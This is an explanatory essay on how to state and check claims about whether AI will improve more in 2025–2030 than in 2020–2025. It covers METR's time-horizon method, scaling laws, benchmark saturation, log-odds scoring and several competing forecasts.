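# Comparing AI progress in 2020–2025 with the progress expected in 2025–2030, and how to judge such claims

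## The claim and the background needed to judge it

In 2020, the best artificial intelligence (AI) language programs could write a plausible paragraph. By 2025, they could hold a conversation, solve competition mathematics and write working software. Researchers and forecasters disagree about whether AI will improve more between 2025 and 2030 than it did between 2020 and 2025.

It isn't obvious how AI progress in 2025–2030 will compare with progress in 2020–2025. Companies got the earlier gains largely by multiplying the computing power, money and staff behind each new model, and they can't do that forever. But AI systems have begun to do part of the work of building their successors, which none could do in 2020. The comparison also depends on what counts as improvement. Mollick (2026) reports in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* that, over the 30 months to October 2026, AI went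 from terrible to superhuman at solving math problems but remained "quite a bad long-form writer". Anyone who wants a single figure for progress has to decide how much weight to give each skill.

Following the field closely did not settle the question either, and reasonable people could have disagreed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen decent arguments that progress that year would be very fast. He judged that AI was probably advancing somewhat faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps.

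### From GPT-3 to the models of late 2026

Most of this history concerns large language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. A network's behavior depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI had built with 175 billion parameters. Its predecessor, GPT-2, was more than 100 times smaller, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Language systems of the time usually needed thousands of labeled examples for each new task, but GPT-3 could often manage with ten to a hundred examples typed into its input and no further training. It could unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and write news articles that people had trouble telling from real ones. It did badly on some tests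 of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com, 2025) calls it the fastest growing technology product in history. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI had then people rank alternative answers and trained the model further to produce the kind they preferred. Most of the public therefore noticed AI some months after the underlying capability existed, so public attention is a poor guide to when progress happened.

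GPT-4 followed in March 2023. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, while GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. Its best-known result is on a simulated bar exam, where OpenAI placed GPT-4 in the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%. GPT-4's ranking was probably too high. A 2023 reanalysis by Martinez, described in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), put it at the 68th percentile of people who took the July exam and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys. On Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, GPT-4 ranked below the fifth percentile. Even so, it had no rival for about a year. By Mollick's count, twenty models have held the lead since then, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

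In 80,000 Hours' guide *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (March 2025, updated October 2026), Benjamin Todd recalls that by 2024 many people suspected that progress from ever-bigger models was slowing. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first reasoning model. A reasoning model learns by trial, error and reward to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a hard exam for American high school students, while the company's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12%. On Codeforces, o1 reached the 89th percentile, eighteen months after GPT-4 had ranked below the fifth.

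OpenAI called 2025 the "year of agents". An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. By the end of the year people were mocking the phrase, but a few months later many software engineers had decided that coding agents were extremely useful. According to 80,000 Hours, the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought in October 2025 that agents would need another decade. In December he tried some newer ones and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

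Figures from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, support the same conclusion. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, then finds the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. For software tasks, that length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, according to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). By September 2026, the best models had passed 16 hours and gone off METR's original scale, according to 80,000 Hours. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

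That is roughly where the frontier stood in December 2026. AI had also produced some startling results in mathematics. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and in October AI systems solved hundreds of important open problems, many of them decades old. But 80,000 Hours notes that the models of September could handle only tasks of about three hours if they had to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports that when METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

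### Where the improvement comes from

Most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 came from pretraining at larger scale. In pretraining, the model reads a stretch of text and predicts the next piece, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely. This is repeated trillions of times. The prediction error, or loss, falls along a regular curve as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) increases. For GPT-4, OpenAI used the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, in which L is the loss, C is compute, c is a floor that more compute cannot lower, and b is negative. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore shrinks the loss above the floor by the same proportion. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with far less compute, as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. Steady gains require compute to keep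 multiplying, and so far it has, by more than four times a year.

Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. 80,000 Hours estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, which means efficiency rises about threefold a year. Because compute itself is also growing fourfold a year, "effective compute" grows about twelvefold a year.

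In reinforcement learning, the method behind o1, the developer gives a model problems with checkable answers, lets it write out its reasoning, and adjusts its parameters to make reasoning that leads to correct answers more likely. Correct solutions can then serve as training data for the next model, which eases the shortage of human text. The method works best where a computer can check the answers, so mathematics and code have improved fastest. In 2024 reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute, so the amount of compute it used could grow very quickly. It now uses more than half, so that amount can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

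Developers can also use more computation when the model answers, which is called inference compute. OpenAI's o1 scored 74% on AIME with one attempt per problem. Its score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. More recently, the models that solved one of the Millennium problems, a famous set of prize questions in mathematics, wrote more than 100 billion tokens (word fragments) to do so. Todd converts that into about a thousand years of human thought.

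Agent software, or scaffolding, turns a model that answers questions into one that carries out projects. It gives the model a memory and a set of tools, and runs it in a loop of planning, acting, recording what happened and revising the plan. A small gain in the model's reliability at each step can greatly improve its odds of finishing a long job, which can look like a sudden leap to the user. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a twenty-step job about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time.

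### Four answers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to progress much faster in 2025–2030 than it did in 2020–2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI already speeds up AI research, so each improvement helps produce the next. They think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but outsiders can check only part of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

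Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, expects a slowdown. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), he argues that training compute has grown so fast because companies keep raising their spending, and that they cannot keep doing this past about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. He also expects natural text to run out at around the same time.

*AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research institute Epoch AI, projects that growth in compute, investment, data and electrical power will continue until 2030. It identifies no single compelling reason for this growth to stop sooner. On that path, the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the compute of 2025's largest, and capabilities will keep improving as compute grows.

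Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, distinguish AI's capabilities from its effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the effects will come more slowly because people and organizations adapt slowly. For example, AI may well speed up the discovery of a drug, but the drug will still have to go through years of clinical trials. This view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025 and which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

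These positions conflict less than they appear to. Nesov expects the slowdown to come after 2027–2029, so it would affect only the end of the 2025–2030 period. One reader who replied to his post thought that progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because it lags behind compute. Someone could accept all of Nesov's argument about money and still expect more progress in 2025–2030 than in 2020–2025. The AI Futures Project and Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI is advancing rapidly on tasks with checkable answers, but they disagree about open-ended work, such as deciding what to research. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task. If they are right, human researchers may remain the bottleneck even when AI excels at tasks with checkable answers.

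Governments can plan without choosing among these. The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, describes five scenarios for 2030 along three paths, without estimating how likely they are. If progress slows, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks. If progress continues, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

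Counting from January 2025, nearly two of the later period's five years have passed, so some predictions can be checked. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) set out a dated scenario in April 2025, and readers can now compare its opening stretch with events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone, himself included, had expected AI to move more slowly than it did. Company leaders mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's report contains a small example of how fast AI has moved. It listed proving a substantive new theorem without human help as a task on which AI had yet to show much improvement, but by October 2026 AI was solving open problems by the hundred. Nesov's argument about money cannot be tested this way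 yet because it concerns years that have not arrived.

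## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

Early in 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a panel audience that AI would make more impressive progress from February 2025 to February 2027 than in the previous two years. This is a paraphrase from Marketing AI Institute's *Sam Altman Just Made Some Eye-Popping Predictions About GPT-5*. The period is almost over, and it is still hard to say whether he was right. The dates make his prediction easier to check, but "impressive" could refer to test scores, revenue or how surprised people feel, so two people who agreed on every fact about those years could still disagree about whether it came true.

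The claim that AI will improve more in 2025–2030 than it did in 2020–2025 also combines several claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

### Choosing what to measure

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that forecasters often treat as one. A capability can exist somewhere, usually inside the company that developed it. People can build it into products and everyday work. It can also measurably change productivity, jobs or national security. A researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. AI could spread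 much faster because it is software, but AI researchers still expect a long gap. In a 2023 survey, their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

One can also count the inputs to AI, such as compute, money and electricity. Epoch AI stated much of its projection to 2030 this way in the report that Google DeepMind commissioned. Inputs are easier to observe than capabilities, but the same inputs can produce quite different capabilities.

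Altman proposed in *Three Observations*, an essay he published after the panel, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the economic value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". If so, regular tenfold increases in compute would bring steady gains in intelligence, while economic value would grow faster than exponentially. This is a rule of thumb and gives no unit for intelligence, but it shows why someone who counts chips and someone who counts revenue could describe the same period in opposite ways.

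Even the direction of change can depend on the measure. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) decline to assert that "the human-AI gap is widening". METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes about half the time. By that measure, AI still handles shorter tasks than professionals do but is catching up.

Test performance also differs from useful work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an 8-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and its human times come from people who know as little about the project as a new hire would. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times those for real work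 inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. A constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Naam also finds that the gap is growing. If so, the two measures would also show different rates of progress.

### Absolute and proportional growth

If y is the chosen quantity and t is time, constant growth follows y = a + bt, where a is the starting value and b is the amount added each year. Exponential growth follows y = a·2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time. Taking logarithms gives log₂ y = log₂ a + t/d, which is a straight line. People who expect exponential growth therefore like to use logarithmic charts, on which a straight line means the proportional pace is steady and a line that bends upward means it is rising.

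Growth is faster than exponential if d itself shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 7, 6.3, 5.7 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 70 months, however many there are. Nothing real can double infinitely often in under six years, so a curve like this can describe growth only for a limited period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits a related curve, among others, to the data: y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity at the date t₀.

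Now take a time horizon that grows from 10 seconds to 1 hour in five years. These are round numbers, though not far from what happened between 2020 and the start of 2025. The horizon has grown 360-fold, which is about 8.5 doublings of seven months each. Here is where it could go in the next five years:

| Growth in the second five years | Horizon at the end | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same number of hours added | 2 hours | 1 |
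| Same doubling time, seven months | 360 hours | 8.5 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | more than 200,000 hours | about 18 |

In the middle row, the proportional pace stays the same, but the first five years added about one hour and the next five add 359, which is 360 times as many. AI therefore improved no faster if progress is measured by doubling time, but far faster if it is measured by hours added. The word "steady" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the 2 hours in the top row, which would look like a collapse on a logarithmic chart.

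Measuring growth in absolute terms can also make ordinary events sound momentous. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December 2025, and by February 2026 the best figure was 12 hours. In hours, the time horizon grew more in those few weeks than in the whole previous history of AI. This happens whenever a quantity more than doubles, so it is little evidence of anything unusual.

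Proportional claims are less sensitive to errors in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, the whole line moves up and its slope stays the same. The slope would change if the errors were worse for long tasks than for short ones, for example because METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that.

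But the same multiple can be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI and compared that with how long the task took people. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI crossed the easy stretch below 30 minutes before 2025, so counting doublings probably overstates the earlier period's progress relative to the later one's. Nobody knows whether another easy stretch, or an unusually hard one, lies beyond the 30-hour tasks at the top of METR's range.

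Some scales don't support proportional claims. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number, and Epoch AI chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It could have picked other numbers, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 "15% better". Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so acceleration on this index means gaining more points per year than before.

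The meaning of "AI progress is exponential" also depends on whether someone has already taken the logarithm of the data. Epoch AI, for example, takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons before fitting curves. A straight line on that scale is exponential growth in hours, and an exponential curve is double-exponential growth in hours.

### Percentage scores

Most benchmark results are percentages, so they can't exceed 100. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), METR introduced the time horizon because a bounded measure such as accuracy can't show whether growth is exponential.

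Percentages also squeeze progress together at both ends. The usual correction is the log-odds transform. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, higher scores are positive and lower ones are negative. Suppose AI gains exactly one unit of log-odds every year on some test:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
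| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

The gain in log-odds is the same between years 2 and 4 as between years 6 and 8, but the score rises by 38 points in the first period and 10 points in the second. Anyone who watched only the scores would think that AI was hopeless for two years, then improved rapidly, then stalled around year 6.

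The same happens with real scores. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the score on MMLU rose from 70.0% to 86.4%, a gain of 16 points, or 1.0 in log-odds. Another gain of 1.0 in log-odds would raise it only to 94.5%. Even that may be out of reach. Margondai and colleagues cite research that found errors in the answer key for 6.5% of MMLU's questions, and a model that answered those questions correctly would be marked wrong.

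A similar problem occurs at the bottom of the scale, where a model can pick up points by guessing. Before estimating ability for one of its indexes, Epoch AI subtracts the score that guessing would earn and divides by the range between that score and the best achievable one. Log-odds remove the obvious squeezing at both ends, but they are still a convention. They treat a step from 5% to 12% as equal to a step from 88% to 95%, though the two may not take the same amount of extra skill.

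### Thresholds, and tasks AI cannot do yet

On any of these scales, an employer mostly cares about the point at which a system is good enough to use. Suppose a company will hand over a type of work once AI can complete 40-hour tasks in half of its attempts. If the time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, it takes 37 months to reach 40 hours. For those three years, the company reads about AI progress but doesn't use AI for this work. Then it hands the work over in a few weeks. Its staff reasonably feel that the change was sudden, even though the doubling time stayed the same.

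If other companies set their thresholds anywhere from 20 to 80 hours, the switch takes place over 14 months, which is still short compared with the years of apparent inactivity before it. Andrej Karpathy's change of mind about coding agents between October and December 2025 may have come from crossing a similar threshold. A sudden change in how people use AI is therefore weak evidence that the underlying pace of progress has changed.

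Thresholds are hardest to predict for work that AI can't do at all. A score of 0% has no log-odds, and if every model so far has scored 0%, there is no slope to extend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, distinguishes two ways of forecasting. One is to extrapolate from what AI can do now and how fast that has been changing. The other is to reason about how hard a task is, given the computation the human brain needs for it, the available training data and the effort of checking whether an AI has done it well. Erdil thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does passably, but reasoning about difficulty is much better for the rest.

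Erdil's main evidence is that past extrapolators missed the important developments. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which left out programming, mathematics, question answering and image generation. Erdil sees the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by only 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the roughly 20% of work that language models could affect and assumed that automating 23% of it would be profitable. That leaves 4.6% of work, and lower costs there would raise total output by less than 1%. Erdil accepts the arithmetic for a technology that is "LLMs, but better", but objects that ten years of progress will bring abilities that no such list contains.

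Erdil bases his own estimate on the brain, which performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so 10^24 operations should be enough to train a human-level system, given the right learning algorithm. AI developers passed that amount around 2023, but they still lack the algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 operations, while humanity had used somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30 on AI by early 2025. Erdil assumes that the total needed to find a good enough algorithm is equally likely to fall within any power of ten between those amounts and 10^45. He expects the total used on AI to grow about 1,000-fold by the end of the decade. That would cover three of the fifteen or more remaining powers of ten, for a chance of around 20%. He halves this in case his model is wrong, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then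 argues that the real figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The 10% deserves little weight because it depends heavily on the width of the range, and the upper end is a physical limit that could be far above the amount actually needed. But his criticism of extrapolation is sound without it. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a forecaster could predict the time horizon on them perfectly until 2030 and still be surprised by what AI learns to do in other fields.

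### Dates, models and expectations

It makes a large difference whether 2025 counts as the last year of the earlier period or the first year of the later one. The best time horizon was a little under an hour at the end of 2024 and, as Sarma and colleagues report, nearly five hours a year later, so this choice moves more than two doublings from one period to the other. The start date also matters, because a period that starts in January 2021 instead of January 2020 leaves out the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which appeared in the middle of 2020.

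If the pace changed partway through the earlier period, a claim should also specify whether it compares 2025–2030 with the average pace of that period or with the pace at its end. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. If an index gains 1 point a year until then and 1.9 points a year afterwards, it gains about 5.7 points from January 2020 to January 2025 and 9.5 points over the next five years. The second gain is 67% larger, even though the pace did not change after April 2024. If both periods start a year later, the difference drops to 44%.

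The version of the test can matter as much as the dates. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over five years, the shorter doubling time would yield almost 14 times as much growth.

The comparison also depends on which models are counted. METR's time horizon page covers only public models, and METR warns that it isn't a complete record of the most capable ones. Companies also have better models that they haven't released. According to Globaia, METR's inside assessment of Anthropic found a faster capability trend than the company's own figure, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. If companies always held models back for the same length of time, counting only public models would shift the dates but not change the pace. If they hold models back for longer in the later period,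 public models will understate progress in that period.

The best model is also a poor guide to typical use. The share of American workers who told pollsters that they did at least some of their work with AI rose from 16% to 21% in the year to late 2025, according to Margondai and colleagues. Over roughly the same year, the best model's time horizon grew about fivefold.

A claim about expected progress also needs the date of the expectation, because forecasts can change within months. 80,000 Hours notes that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought in autumn 2024 that AGI might be as little as ten years away, and by January 2025 put it at three to five years. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made her predictions for 2026 on January 14 of that year. The next month she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the ones about software engineering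 "already feel much too conservative". People who looked at the same chart in 2025 could also expect different things, depending on which period they extrapolated from. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives a doubling time of seven months for the whole period since 2019 and four months since 2024. At the four-month rate, AI would be able to do a month of software work by the end of 2027. From the same starting point, the seven-month rate would take 75% longer.

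Finally, a forecast should specify whether it allows for a deliberate slowdown, which by the summer of 2026 was front-page news in the United States. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no such slowdown. If a slowdown delays that researcher past 2027, an unconditional forecast for 2027 would be wrong, but the AI Futures Project's would not have failed, because its condition was not met.

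### A checkable claim, and three repairs

Putting these choices together gives a sentence like this:

> Unless governments or developers deliberately slow AI down, the 50% time horizon of the best public model on METR's software tasks will double more times between January 1, 2025 and January 1, 2030 than it did between January 1, 2020 and January 1, 2025. This forecast was made in December 2026.

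This wording is clumsy, but people who disagree about AI could bet on it. They would need one more rule, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the task set it used until late 2026. If METR changes its tasks, it should also run the best model of January 2025 on the new ones, so that the start and end of the later period are measured on the same tasks.

Altman's prediction needs a quantity. It could be restated as "The best public model's ECI score will rise by more points from February 2025 to February 2027 than it did from February 2023 to February 2025." He may have meant something else, but we can check this version within about three months.

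Journalists often turn METR's results into a claim about AI in general. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) reported that, according to METR, AI is getting twice as good roughly every seven months. METR's finding was narrower: "From 2019 to early 2025, the length of software tasks that the best public models could complete half the time doubled about every seven months." By the time the article appeared, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was already about three months.

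*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extrapolates the seven-month trend to AI that is "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". The underlying chart shows the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. GPT-4's 50% horizon was about 4 minutes, and the 80% horizon is usually about a quarter of the 50% one, so GPT-4's 80% horizon was about one minute. Multiplying that by 5000 gives about 83 hours. A checkable version of the claim is therefore: "If the time horizon keeps doubling every seven months, the best model of 2030 will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about two working weeks."

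## Measuring progress from 2020 to 2025

It is hard to measure how much AI improved between 2020 and 2025. Ideally, one would give the best models of both years the same test and compare the scores, but almost every test is either too hard for the older models or too easy for the newer ones.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, ran old and new models on three sets of tasks for METR. SWAA consists of single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. HCAST has longer jobs, from about a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven machine learning research projects, and people get eight hours for each. The average success rates were:

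| Task set | GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | o1 (December 2024) | o3 (April 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWAA | 65% | 95% | 98% | 100% | not reported |
| HCAST | 0% | 1% | 23% | 54% | 65% |
| RE-Bench | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 40% |

The apparent timing of AI progress depends on the benchmark. Scores on SWAA were already close to the maximum by March 2023, while scores on RE-Bench barely rose before 2025 and then went from 7% to 40% in four months.

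Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). *A benchmark is a sensor* explains why it is hard to design a test that avoids this. If all the questions are about equally difficult, the test measures a narrow range of ability well and everything else badly. If they range from easy to very hard, only a few questions measure any one level of ability, so the results are noisy.

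METR and Epoch AI both get around the problem by combining many tests. METR ranks tasks by how long they take people, and Epoch AI works out how hard each test is from AI models' scores.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first timed professionals it had hired from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of experience on average, and METR paid them bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts at 170 tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes 8 hours. METR's researchers had to estimate the length of 21 of the HCAST tasks.

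Each model then attempts the same tasks, about eight times each, using agent software that lets it run commands and write Python code. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

Next, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's results. When a task's length t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

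The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. For 80%, it is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is one hour and β is 0.86, the model should succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. That slope is fairly typical, because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that, if horizons double every seven months, AI can do a task 80% of the time about 14 months after it can do it half the time.

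A model's success rate on individual tasks at its 50% horizon can be much higher or lower than 50%. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

A model's time horizon also doesn't mean that the model matches a person who has that much time. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to the people they had hired, the human time horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid these people for up to eight hours per task. The researchers think this figure is artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to another task.

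The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported the seven-month doubling time in March 2025. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. The current version of the paper, which adds o3, gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

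### Horizons from seconds to hours

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the tasks and remeasured many of the models. The table gives the new values beside the original ones, which Epoch AI has collected, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds (4–15) | not measured |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds (14–59) | not measured |
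| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes (2.5–9.7) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes (29–93) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours (1.8–20) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |

On January 1, 2020, the best model on METR's chart was GPT-2, with a time horizon of about 2 seconds. On January 1, 2025, it was o1, at 39 minutes, which is about ten doublings. The fitted line gives about nine, and the confidence interval for the doubling time implies between 7.6 and 11 doublings. If the earlier period runs from January 2021 to January 2026 instead, the best models at its start and end are GPT-3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the horizon doubles about eleven times.

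The early figures are less reliable than their intervals suggest. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested two later models that the company advertised as equivalent. GPT-2 could not take in enough text to work with METR's agent software, so Kwa and colleagues gave it zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. This is reasonable, since the much more capable GPT-3 also scored zero, but it leaves the horizons of the first three models depending almost entirely on 66 very short tasks. Some of these are multiple-choice questions that a model guessing at random would get right a quarter of the time. The longest of the 66 takes 30 seconds and the shortest HCAST task takes about a minute, so METR had no tasks in the range where GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds falls.

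METR also timed the short tasks differently. Its own staff did them in a purpose-built web app, and METR counted only the time they spent reading the question and choosing an answer. On HCAST tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. METR's usual setup adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds. If the short tasks had included ten seconds of this overhead, GPT-2's horizon would have been roughly 12 seconds instead of 2, and the earlier period would have had seven or eight doublings instead of ten.

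There is some evidence that not all of this large correction is needed. Kwa and colleagues also fitted a trend to the longer tasks alone, using only models from 2023 onwards. This trend had a doubling time of 172 days and, when extended backwards, agreed with the early measurements to within the margin of error.

METR was running out of hard tasks. The original set had only 14 that took people eight hours or more, which is why the first confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extends to 20 hours. *How to game the METR plot* objects that a model could raise its time horizon by getting a few long tasks right, through luck or overfitting. The revised set has 31 long tasks, but METR measured how long people took on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

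Those estimates are rough. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, and 80% of single human attempts within a factor of three. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the long tasks were longer than their ratings, because they had counted only successful attempts and people failed more than half the time on many of those tasks. According to the 2026 analysis, the longest tasks may instead be shorter than their ratings, because the longest tasks in a noisy set of estimates are mostly ones that somebody overestimated.

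The 2026 analysis also reports a mistake in how METR had fitted its curves. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 in the table may be somewhat high. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and even an error of a factor of two would be only one doubling out of about ten. An error that large would matter a lot when judging what a particular model can do, but much less when comparing 2020 with 2025.

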